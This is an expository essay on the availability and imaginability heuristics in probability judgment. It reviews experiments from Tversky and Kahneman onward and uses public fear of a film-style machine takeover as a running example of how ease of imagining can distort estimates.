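# Imaginability as a proxy for probability, and what it means for public concern about advanced AI

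## What it means to judge probability by imagining

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. Psychologists have studied this habit since the early 1970s, mostly with word puzzles, lists of names and everyday hazards. Commentators now cite it when they ask whether public worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a response to a real danger or to popular films.

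Most people can picture a military computer network turning on its builders, seizing their weapons and hunting the survivors within a second or two, because they have seen it in films many times. They can picture a car skidding into a ditch on a wet road just as easily, because they have seen a skid or nearly had one. Someone who judged probability only by ease of picturing would call the two events equally likely, even though cars slide off wet roads every day and no machine has ever taken over the world. Real people also have other information to use, and how much weight they give to ease is a question for experiments.

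### Recalling and constructing

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) gives the standard account, based on ten studies with about 1,500 participants. It describes a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. People using the availability heuristic judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances or scenarios come to mind. They can sense how easy this would be without bringing any to mind, much as they can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

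That sense is quite accurate. In one study, students looked at a grid of nine letters for seven seconds and estimated how many words they could make from it in two minutes, while other students actually made the words. Across sixteen grids, the estimates and the real totals correlated at 0.96. A parallel study using categories such as flowers and Russian novelists found a correlation of 0.93. Errors arise when people use this sense of ease to judge something else, such as probability.

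People can bring instances to mind by retrieval or by construction. Someone estimating the local divorce rate can retrieve divorces among acquaintances, and someone judging whether a politician will lose an election can construct ways in which support might drain away. Both can mislead. To test retrieval, Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Those who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Another 99 people said which sex had more names on the list, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. To test construction, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, is more common as the first or third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think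 of, and 105 people favoured first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records that this result held up in a 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants.

Nobody can recall a machine takeover, so a person judging its probability would in principle have to imagine one. Many people will instead recall a scene from a film, which is not an instance of the event.

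### The path problem

In the clearest demonstration in the 1973 paper, people judge which of two diagrams made of crosses has more paths from the top row to the bottom. Diagram A has three rows of eight crosses, and Diagram B has nine rows of two. A path passes through exactly one cross in each row.

A path in A involves three choices with eight options each, and a path in B involves nine choices with two options each, so A and B both have 512 paths (8³ = 2⁹ = 512). Yet 46 of 54 people thought A had more. The median estimates were 40 paths for A and 18 for B, both far too low.

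Tversky and Kahneman attribute the gap to how easily people notice the paths. The most obvious paths are the straight columns, and A has eight of those while B has two. Paths in A are also easier to tell apart, because two paths picked at random share only about an eighth of their crosses in A, compared with half in B. Finally, paths in A are easier to visualize because they have three crosses rather than nine.

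Here the true number stayed fixed while the ease varied, and the judgments varied with the ease. (Ease was not measured in this task, only inferred from the look of the diagrams.) This is good evidence that unequal ease can produce unequal judgments of equal quantities, but it is no evidence that equal ease produces equal judgments. Similarly, taller people tend to weigh more, but two people of the same height can have very different weights. To test whether equal ease produces equal judgments, an experimenter would have to ask people about two things that are equally easy to picture but very different in number, and see whether they gave the same answer for both. None of the ten studies did this.

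One of them gives a reason to doubt that people rely only on ease. Participants saw a diagram of six rows, each with five X's and one O. They estimated how many paths, taking one symbol from each row, contain six X's and how many contain five X's and one O. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 all-X paths and 6 × 5⁵ = 18,750 paths with a single O, because the O can fall in any of six rows. All-X paths are easier to trace, and 54 of 73 people wrongly thought them more numerous. Another group got the same problem, with the same odds, as a card game in which six players each draw a card from a shuffled deck where five-sixths of the cards carry an X. In this version, 71 of 82 people correctly judged five X's and one O the more frequent result. The paper's explanation is that the diagram led people to trace single paths and judge by ease, while the card game led them to ask which result most resembles the deck,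 a different rule of thumb called representativeness.

### Events with no record to count

The number of paths or words can be found by counting, but the probability of a machine takeover has no right answer that can be found that way. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that the same is true of a particular recession, operation or divorce, since each is in some way unique. They discussed such events in the paper's closing section, which contains no experiments, and described their remarks there on likely sources of bias as speculation.

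They suggested that someone judging whether a certain couple will divorce may search memory for similar couples, or may try to build a story in which this couple separates. When an event seems so unusual that the past is no guide, people rely on constructing scenarios that lead from the present to the event. They take the plausibility of those scenarios, or the difficulty of producing them, as a clue to how likely the event is. If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, they judge the event impossible or very unlikely. If many come to mind, or a single compelling one, the event seems probable.

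That account describes two clues to probability, how hard the story was to produce and how good it is, and they can conflict. A film gives its audience a finished story, so they don't have to produce one themselves, but the story may still be poor.

Tversky and Kahneman also expected people to build scenarios badly, holding most factors constant and varying only the obvious ones. People would find their own plans easier to think of than an opponent's, like a mediocre chess player who discovers new possibilities on switching sides. Once they had settled on one story, they would struggle to think of others that end differently. The paper's one real-world case of failed imagination suggests too little fear. Robert Kates, a geographer who studied flood plains in the early 1960s, found that managers could not easily imagine a flood unlike any they had known, and seemed to treat recent floods as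 the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many people must have noticed that an accidental thermonuclear war seemed more likely after they had watched a movie that vividly portrayed one. They also remarked that an accident seems more probable for a while after seeing an overturned car at the roadside. Both remarks appeal to readers' own experience. Tversky and Kahneman had no film audience, no comparison group and no estimate from before the film, though later researchers did question real film audiences. Even taken at face value, the film remark concerns a single event that seems more likely after the film than before it. It does not imply that accidental nuclear war and a car crash come to seem equally likely once both are easy to picture.

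Precedents are very scarce for AI. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner argues that there have been so few world-ending events, especially from new technology, that people, including experts, are as likely to draw on fictional examples as on real ones. This is a reasonable extension of the 1973 argument, though it leaves open how much fictional examples change people's probability estimates.

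A year after the first paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave the constructive side of the heuristic its own label, "biases of imaginability", in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Their example was the number of committees that can be formed from ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and also 45 of eight, because every choice of two leaves a group of eight behind. Small committees are easier to imagine, and the median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

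Their real-life example was an adventurous expedition. People assess its risk by imagining difficulties it could not cope with, so someone who portrays many of these vividly can make the trip look exceedingly dangerous, whatever the real chance of disaster. But if some dangers are hard to conceive of or never come to mind, people may grossly underestimate the risk. Like the film remark, this is an illustration without data. By the same reasoning, though, people would worry too little about any failure of an AI system that nobody has yet pictured, so critics are wrong to cite the heuristic only to explain why people worry too much, as they commonly do in arguments about AI.

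### Imaginable, vivid, plausible, possible, probable

The expedition example mixes how many difficulties there are, how vividly someone describes them and how easily they come to mind. *Judgment under Uncertainty* also describes availability as a way to assess the "plausibility of a particular development" in its summary, but as a way to assess probability in the body of the article. A scenario can have one of these properties without the others.

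*Imaginability* is how easily a person can form a mental picture or story of an event, whether or not it has ever happened. It depends on the person as well as the event.

*Vividness* is how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a description or image is. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, cite a widely used definition from Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, under which information is vivid when it engages the emotions, is concrete enough to call up images, and feels close in time, in space or to the senses. They distinguish this from a person's capacity to visualize things, which is also called vividness. Even the narrower notion may be a mixture, since according to *Vividness and content* (2024), a philosophical article, the usual psychological measure of vivid experience lumps its intensity together with its specificity. A vivid event need not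 be easy to imagine. A layperson may be unable to picture a rare operation unaided, even if a surgeon's account of it is full of striking detail, while a car in a ditch is easy to picture but not very striking.

*Plausibility* is how well a scenario fits what a person already knows. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, hold that a scenario is plausible when many separate pieces of knowledge support it and it needs little conjecture and no convoluted explanation. They compare a balloon that lands on a pin and bursts with one that lands on a pin and melts. The melting balloon is easy to picture, but it makes sense only if the pin was extremely hot. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, reviewed competing definitions and treated plausibility as whether it makes sense that an event could unfold as it did. One of the definitions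 they list equates plausibility with likelihood, which would erase the distinction between the two.

An event is either *possible* or not, depending on whether anything rules it out. Its *probability* is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1. Plausibility has no such limit, so two incompatible stories about next year's election can both be very plausible even though they cannot both have an 80% chance of coming true.

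Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that futurists, too, often use the three terms interchangeably. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes policymakers who use fictional scenarios to predict how AI will affect security, and who commonly stop thinking probabilistically when they do. A good scenario can persuade readers that an outcome is possible, and perhaps plausible, but it does not supply a probability.

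### The weak claim and the strong claim

People often confuse two claims about imagining and probability. The *weak claim* is that making an event easier to imagine leads people to judge it more probable. The *strong claim* is that people judge equally imaginable events equally probable, even when the real probabilities differ greatly.

Let I be how easily a person can imagine an event and J the probability that person assigns to it. Under the strong claim, J = f(I), so J depends only on I. Under the weak claim, J = g(I, K), where K is everything else the person might use, such as remembered frequencies, published statistics, expert opinion or the plausibility of the story, and J rises with I when K stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a machine takeover a 1 in 10,000 chance and a skid on a wet road 1 in 100. After a gripping film, the takeover is as easy to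 picture as the skid, and the person's estimate for it rises to 1 in 1,000. The weak claim holds for this person because the estimate rose with ease of imagining. The strong claim fails because it requires equal estimates for events that are equally easy to imagine, and these two still differ by a factor of ten.

The weak and strong claims also call for different experiments. Researchers can test the weak claim with one event by having only some people imagine it and then comparing everyone's estimates. To test the strong claim, they need at least two events that people find equally easy to imagine but that differ widely in how often they happen. Tversky and Kahneman never asserted the strong claim. They held that people rely on a limited number of heuristics, including availability, and their card game shows that people set availability aside when the wording of a problem points them to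 another way of judging.

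## When ease of imagining is a good guide to probability and when it is not

Someone who judges probability only by ease of imagining is answering the wrong question. Estimating the probability of a flood requires weighing rainfall records, river levels and the state of the levees. Judging how readily a flood comes to mind is much easier, and a person may do that instead without noticing.

### Answering an easier question

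Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, named this process *attribute substitution*. A person who has to assess one attribute (the target attribute) instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know the figure, but most can tell immediately whether quick breakups come to mind, and they turn that impression into a percentage.

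For an unprecedented event, "How readily can I picture it?" is easier to answer than "How likely is it?", so people answer the first question and turn an answer such as "quite readily" into a probability such as 1 in 100.

The last step, converting ease into a probability, is the vaguest. Ease has no units, and the definition of attribute substitution doesn't specify whether an event that is very easy to imagine should be judged 1% or 20% likely. The strong claim requires only that a person always converts ease in the same way and uses nothing else. Kahneman and Frederick did not think people always do this. In their model, slower, more deliberate reasoning can correct the first answer, and people who notice that they have answered a different question adjust or abandon their answer. For example, someone might picture a plane crash, then remember how many flights land safely and lower their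 estimate.

The best evidence for substitution concerns similarity, not ease of imagining. An experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973 used a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., an intelligent, orderly man with little creativity or sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated the relative sizes of the fields. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each.

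The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and estimated size correlated at −0.65. They had also told the third group that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from when Tom was in high school, which was a good reason to ignore it and go by the size of the fields. The third group's rankings still correlated with resemblance at 0.97.

The same design would suit imaginability, with one group rating how easy various events are to picture and another rating how probable they are. But Kahneman's examples deal with similarity and with the relative strength of basketball teams. The 0.97 is a correlation between group averages, which hides disagreement among individuals, and the rankings don't show what probabilities people would have given.

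### Simulating an event

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) compares constructing a scenario to running a computer model. Suppose someone has to judge how likely American forces are to intervene to secure the Saudi oilfields within ten years. They start with the world roughly as it is and look for a path to armed intervention. The easier it is to reach that outcome, the more likely it seems.

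Kahneman and Tversky likened the result of mental simulation to a Monte Carlo estimate, which a statistician gets by running a model many times with random inputs and counting the outcomes. The comparison makes mental simulation sound more reliable than it is, since a person runs through a few scenarios at most and does not choose the inputs at random.

To find out which changes people imagine easily, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story about Mr. Jones, a banker who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car at an intersection. In one version, Jones left work at his regular time but took an unusual route home. In the other, he took his regular route but left early. About sixty students read each version and completed the family's thought, "If only...". Of those who read the unusual-route version, 33 undid the accident by changing the route, compared with 8 who read the other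 version. Of those who read the early-departure version, 16 changed the time he left, compared with 2 who read the other version. Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds sooner, even though it was an extraordinary coincidence that the two vehicles met there at that moment.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people readily make "downhill" changes, which remove something surprising from a story, and seldom make "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely. So how easily people can simulate an event depends on what seems normal, which is not the same as what is probable. They called these results preliminary. The students were also rewriting past events, and the paper offers hypotheses about forecasts but no data on them.

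One hypothesis is that people overrate outcomes that come about through dramatic events and underrate those that build up slowly. Another is that they overrate an outcome with one plausible path relative to one with many unlikely paths. The second bias could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 2% chance. No single failure seems worrying, yet the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If these hypotheses are right, a person could overrate the chance of one dramatic AI disaster and still underrate the chance of AI disasters as a whole, because most of the ways they could happen are undramatic.

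### Why ease often tracks frequency

How easily people can imagine an event is usually a useful clue to its probability. Tversky and Kahneman called availability "ecologically valid", meaning that in real life, frequent events are generally easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. Repetition strengthens an association in memory, so a strong association is a sign that something has happened often. For example, a commuter who can easily picture a traffic jam at a junction has probably sat in several there.

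*Judgment under Uncertainty* compares heuristics of this kind to judging distance by eye. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so people who go by sharpness are often right. But they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days, because the air also affects how sharp things look. Similarly, a film can make a danger much easier to picture without making it more likely.

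One of the 1973 experiments measured both influences on ease at once. Tversky and Kahneman played 98 people a recording of twenty word pairs, ten of them played twice and ten three times. Half the pairs had an obvious link, such as knife and fork, and half had none, such as head and fork. Thirty of the listeners then tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first. For unlinked pairs, they succeeded 31% of the time after two hearings and 41% after three, so recall reflected frequency. For linked pairs heard three times, they succeeded 85% of the time, so a link between the words made far more difference than an extra hearing. The other 68 listeners judged how often they had heard each pair. They correctly gave higher frequencies to pairs played more often, but mistakenly gave higher frequencies to linked pairs as well.

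A similar experiment used pairs of personality traits. Listeners recalled 41% of the linked pairs and only 19% of the unlinked ones, yet Tversky and Kahneman described the resulting bias in frequency estimates as slight, and the estimates as generally accurate. If listeners had relied on recall alone, a gap that wide should have distorted their estimates badly, so they presumably had other information about how often they had heard each pair.

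Strong wishes and fears can also make rare outcomes easy to imagine. People dwell on winning the lottery or dying in a plane crash because so much is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that dwelling on such outcomes makes them easier to bring to mind, so they seem more likely than they are. If so, people will tend to overestimate the probability of a catastrophe partly because it would be so bad.

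### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much ease of picturing should count. Let H be the claim that an event will happen, and E the fact that it is easy to picture. In odds form, the rule is:

odds of H given E = odds of H before E × [P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)]

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability that the event would be easy to picture if it were going to happen, divided by the probability that it would be easy to picture if it were not going to happen.

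The numbers in this example are invented. An ordinary hazard, such as a burst pipe in a particular house this winter, has a probability of 1 in 100. A speculative hazard that has never occurred has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Fiction has made the speculative hazard as easy to picture as the burst pipe, and the chance of this happening was 0.9 whether or not the hazard was coming. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9,999. Someone who judges probability only by ease of imagining, and so gives both hazards 1 in 100, overestimates the speculative one a hundredfold.

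Ease of imagining would justify that answer only if the likelihood ratio were 101, the factor that turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of 1 to 99. Here the ratio can be at most about 1.1, because its numerator cannot exceed 1 and its denominator is 0.9.

The assumption that the ratio is exactly 1 may be slightly wrong. Novelists read the news, and they might write more about a danger if scientists had already seen signs of it. Suppose the chance that the hazard is easy to picture is 0.9 if it is coming and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700. Ease of imagining can be stronger evidence for the burst pipe. If the owner can easily picture a burst pipe because several neighbours with the same plumbing have had one, the ratio might be 3, and the probability would rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 34.

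The 1 in 10,000 in the example was an assumption, so the example does not show that speculative hazards are improbable. If other evidence had put the probability at 1 in 10, a ratio of 1 would have left it there, so calling a danger science fiction does not refute it.

People who judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall or imagine it often consider only the cases in which it happened. Tversky and Kahneman described a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. He recalls that nearly all the suicidal patients he has known were severely depressed. But he also needs to know how common severe depression is among patients who never attempted suicide, and they are harder to remember because nothing so dramatic happened to them. Someone impressed by how easy a catastrophe is to picture should likewise consider catastrophes that are just as easy to picture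 but have never happened, such as alien invasions.

### Dangers that nobody pictures

The same rule applies to events that are hard to picture. If people would fail to picture a disaster whether or not it was coming, their failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason to think the disaster less likely. Yet Tversky and Kahneman expected people to dismiss an event when no reasonable scenario came to mind.

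Their example was Kates's flood-plain study, which he finished in 1962. He questioned homeowners, landlords and business owners in LaFollette, a Tennessee town that had a major flood in 1950, and compared them with people in five other towns. Most of the LaFollette respondents saw the 1950 flood as one of a series. But residents' ability to envision a flood fell off sharply once it was much larger than the recent ones, according to *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, a tribute William Travis wrote after Kates died in 2018.

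Their concern also faded. Several business owners had stocked up on sandbags right after the flood, then gradually got rid of the sand and kept the bags. By the time of the interviews, they were not sure where the bags were.

Experts had trouble with extreme floods too. Kates found an engineering estimate of the local creek's 1,000-year flood (one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year) that was about one and a half times as large as another source's figure for the maximum probable flood.

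Interviews cannot show that poor imagination kept people from preparing. Kates also met people who ignored outcomes that threatened them, and some residents believed that dredging the creek had removed the danger. They may have been able to picture a worse flood but thought it would not come. A later survey of floodplain residents in New York City, *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, found that they overestimated the chance of a flood but underestimated the damage it would do. That fits Kates's finding that people can expect another flood without imagining how bad it could be.

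*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence that people overlook what does not come to mind. Participants saw a fault tree, a branching diagram of the problems that could stop a car from starting, and judged how complete it was. People who saw a version with half the causes missing thought it about as complete as people who saw the full version did. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were about as insensitive to the gaps. The mechanics had presumably dealt with many of the missing faults at work, so they probably knew about these faults but did not think of them because the diagram did not show them.

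People can also find it hard to imagine a common hazard happening to them. Slovic and colleagues point out that bad drivers speed and follow too closely on trip after trip without an accident, while the news shows them other people's accidents. These drivers may conclude that they are unusually skilful and see no need for a seat belt.

### Conceivable, possible and probable

Philosophers have long disagreed about the more modest inference that something is possible because we can conceive of it. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), called it an established maxim that nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible. His examples were a golden mountain, which we can imagine and so conclude could exist, and a mountain without a valley, which we cannot imagine and so regard as impossible.

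However, people often seem to imagine impossible things. In *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), Stephen Yablo defended a more careful version of Hume's maxim. For Yablo, to conceive of something is to imagine a situation that one takes to make it true. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when Yablo wrote, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone can imagine a computer announcing an exception, but the computer might be faulty, so they have not yet imagined a situation in which the conjecture is false. Yablo held that conceiving of something in this demanding sense gives a person some evidence that it is possible, though later discoveries can overturn that evidence.

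Peter van Inwagen, in *Modal Epistemology* (1998), objected that people can rarely pass this test outside everyday matters. His example was transparent iron. People can easily picture a scientist holding up a clear lump of metal and collecting a Nobel Prize for it, but they have then imagined only a prize ceremony. To imagine a world that really contains transparent iron, they would need the kind of structural detail that physicists use to explain how materials behave. Van Inwagen argued that picturing the ceremony is no reason to think transparent iron possible, though he did not say it is impossible.

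Van Inwagen's objection applies to many disaster films. Filmmakers can show robots walking through a ruined city without working out how the robots got their weapons or why nobody could switch them off. Viewers can easily picture those scenes without imagining a machine takeover in the detail he asks for.

Even if Hume was right that whatever we can conceive is possible, we can infer very little about an event's probability from its being possible. Both hazards in the worked example are possible, but one is a hundred times as likely as the other. Hume also thought we could conceive of the sun not rising tomorrow, but people don't plan for that because it is so unlikely.

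## Experiments that make an event easier to imagine

Psychologists have tested the weak claim since the 1970s by having some people imagine an uncertain event and comparing their estimates of its probability with those of people who did not. Most of these experiments have found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. The reason is less clear, because imagining an event makes it easier to picture later but also gives people reasons to expect it and distracts them from what else could happen.

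### An election, an arrest and an invented disease

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll had some of 97 undergraduates imagine Jimmy Carter winning and the others imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who had imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than students who had imagined a Ford victory.

Carroll wanted to know whether imagining an event was enough to make it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment from the year before Carroll's, in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and had them explain why a patient might later do something in particular, such as commit suicide. They came to think that event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Perhaps working out the causes of an event makes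 it seem likely. Carroll therefore had some of his students explain the election result as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

In his second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted. Teams earn bowl invitations by winning games, so students who expected an invitation should have predicted more wins too. Perhaps they had pictured the bowl game, which is easier to picture than a win-loss record. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest difference in predicted records. If imagining a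 good season really did affect only the bowl prediction, then imagining an outcome can change one prediction without changing others that should change with it.

In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter studied personal events rather than public ones. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) summarizes the results. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance.

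A wish to please the experimenter is unlikely to explain the cable result, because the homeowners had to pay for a subscription rather than just give a higher rating. But buying cable is not a judgment of probability. The homeowners may have imagined pleasant evenings in front of the television and wanted them, without changing their minds about how likely anything was.

Sherman and colleagues then tested whether an event seems less likely when people find it hard to imagine. They told some students about an invented disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and told others that it had obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Trying to imagine the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, and less likely if they were obscure.

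Among the early experiments, this one is the best evidence that how easily people can imagine an event affects how likely it seems. If thinking about an event were enough to make it seem more likely, both diseases should have seemed more likely. The result also suggests that imagining AI disasters could make people either more or less worried. Someone who recalls a film's robot army may become more worried, while someone who tries and fails to work out how a program on a server could acquire an army may become less worried. Neither reaction would be a good guide to the real danger.

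### Imagining the same event repeatedly

If the effect depends on how easily people can imagine an event, repetition should strengthen the effect, because practice makes an event easier to imagine. Craig Anderson reported in 1983 that the more often people imagined doing something, such as giving blood, the more they expected to do it. But he told them not to imagine exactly the same episode twice, and he did not measure how easy the imagining was.

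In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had people imagine the same episode repeatedly and rate how easy it was. Thirty students at Boston University each listed 110 people they knew, 110 places they had visited and 110 portable objects. The researchers combined the best of these at random, so a student might have to imagine an episode involving a particular friend, Fenway Park and a phone. This ensured that the students imagined a new event rather than remembering one.

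A week later, each student imagined 90 such encounters, spending 12.5 seconds on each. A third had to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day the students imagined half of the encounters three more times. Then, after a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 again and rated them on several five-point scales. By then they had imagined some encounters once that day and others four times. The average ratings were:

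| Kind of event | Ease after one | Ease after four | Plausibility after one | Plausibility after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 3.04 | 4.02 | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 3.04 | 3.98 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 3.04 | 3.77 | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition made all three kinds of event easier to imagine, but only the pleasant and unpleasant ones became reliably more plausible. Neutral events rose by 0.73 in ease and by 0.13 in plausibility, and the rise in plausibility could have been chance. Thirty students are too few to rule out a small effect, but something other than ease seems to influence plausibility.

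The ratings after one repetition also count against the strong claim. The three kinds of event were equally easy to imagine, yet the students rated unpleasant events less plausible than neutral ones. Afterwards, half of the students estimated how much of their daily experience over the next five years would be of each kind. Their estimates were 44% neutral, 38% pleasant and 18% unpleasant, the same order as their plausibility ratings. They apparently relied on what they knew about their lives as well as on how easily they could imagine the events. After four repetitions, however, the plausibility ratings for the three kinds did not differ significantly, so repeated imagining had removed a distinction that the students had good reason to make.

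Students whose ease ratings rose more with repetition tended to show a larger rise in plausibility ratings (a correlation of 0.42 for pleasant and unpleasant events together). The rise in plausibility had a similar correlation with the rise in how detailed the events were (0.38) and a higher one with the rise in how emotionally arousing they were (0.59). Because ease, detail and arousal rose together, the experiment can't show which of them made the events more plausible. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a 2015 follow-up with 22 people, again found that people rated events they had imagined often as more plausible (2.93 against 2.60).

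Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings for such novel events would all fall at the bottom of the scale. This was sensible, but a story can become more plausible without its probability changing much. Anyone studying how people judge very unlikely disasters faces the same difficulty.

Repeatedly imagining an event does not always make it seem more plausible. In *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard et al., 2013), people repeatedly imagined how events in their own past could have turned out differently. These alternatives became easier to imagine and more detailed, but seemed less plausible. Perhaps each repetition reminded people of what had really happened.

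### When people already know the answer

Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D’Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, proposed that imagining an event changes belief in it only when people have no clear knowledge to go on. In their first experiment, 32 young adults looked through a list of 46 everyday events, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. Each chose five plausible events that fitted their plans for the next month and five implausible ones that did not, such as a bike ride for someone who had no bike and could barely ride one. They imagined each chosen event three times and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed it would happen.

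Repeatedly imagining an event had no detectable effect on belief in it, whether the event was plausible or implausible. The data were 11 times more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one for plausible events, and 7 times more probable for implausible events. By the third time, people imagined the events in more detail and brought them to mind in under 5 seconds, compared with about 13 or 14 seconds at first. But they did not rate the events as any easier to imagine. The experiment therefore shows that people can imagine an event faster and in more detail without believing in it more, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the events had also felt easier to imagine.

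In the second experiment, 69 people each thought of five events that would certainly happen in the next month and five that might or might not. Both kinds felt easier to imagine with repetition, but belief that the events would happen rose only for the uncertain ones. The third time people imagined an uncertain event, the odds of a higher belief rating were 1.75 times what they had been the first time. Repetition no longer had a separate effect on belief when the researchers controlled for either ease or detail of imagining, so either could have been responsible.

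People strongly believed in the certain events from the start, so their belief had little room to rise. The implausible bike ride is more interesting because belief in it could have risen a lot but did not.

Most people have no firm knowledge of whether an AI system could seize power. If Garcia Jimenez and colleagues are right, a machine takeover can therefore come to seem more likely to them when films lead them to imagine it repeatedly. An engineer who already has a settled view either way should be less affected.

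But the experiments were about people's own lives over the next month. Participants knew whether they owned a bike and what they had planned for the weekend. People have no such personal knowledge to draw on when they judge the chance of a machine takeover. Repetition also sways people more when they judge general statements. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues cite research in which people rated the statement that the earth is a perfect square as less false after several repetitions, though they still called it false. If beliefs about AI are more like beliefs about general facts than beliefs about next month's plans, knowledge may offer less protection than the bike ride example suggests.

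### Forgetting the alternatives

Imagining a Carter victory makes it easier for a student to picture afterwards, but that may not be why it seems more likely. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments on imagining and explaining, Derek Koehler argued instead that people who imagine an outcome temporarily assume it is true. They then look for and interpret evidence with that outcome in mind, and neglect the others. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they find it easy to picture.

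The invented disease is a problem for Koehler's account, because trying to imagine the obscure symptoms lowered people's estimates. He could reply that students who failed to imagine the disease never treated it as true, or that they did but found it fitted badly with what they knew. Carroll's election experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Explaining the result had no effect beyond that of imagining it, but students who were only asked to imagine a Carter victory may have thought of reasons for it anyway.

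If people neglect the alternatives, getting them to consider one should undo the effect. Hirt and Markman tested this in May and June 1993 with 115 baseball fans. The fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in the National League East. Some then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down what might explain it. Others did this for Montreal and then for a second team. Everyone then estimated the probability that Montreal would win.

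| What the fans explained | Average probability of Montreal winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Montreal winning | 69% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% |
| Montreal, then another team they chose | 45% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64% |

Explaining a Montreal victory raised its judged probability by 23 percentage points. Explaining a victory by St. Louis or Chicago as well removed most or all of that increase, but explaining one by Florida did not. Florida was in its first season, and fans ranked it far below the other six teams. Explaining an alternative therefore reduces people's confidence in an outcome only if they find the alternative plausible.

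The fans also predicted the order in which the teams would finish. Philadelphia was leading the division at the time and later won it. Fans who had explained only a Montreal victory ranked Philadelphia third on average (3.16). Those who then explained a victory by St. Louis or Chicago ranked it about second, although nobody had asked them to think about Philadelphia. Considering one plausible alternative seems to have reminded them of another. Among the fans who explained only a Montreal victory, those who knew more about baseball gave Montreal a lower chance, which fits the finding that imagining an event has less effect on people with relevant knowledge.

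The increase from 46% to 69% multiplies the odds by only about 2.6. If imagining had the same effect on a hazard that someone had put at 1 in 10,000, the estimate would rise to roughly 1 in 4,000, still far below the 1 in 100 of an ordinary hazard. The effect might be a different size for so rare an event, but the arithmetic shows how an experiment can strongly support the weak claim while giving almost no support to the strong one.

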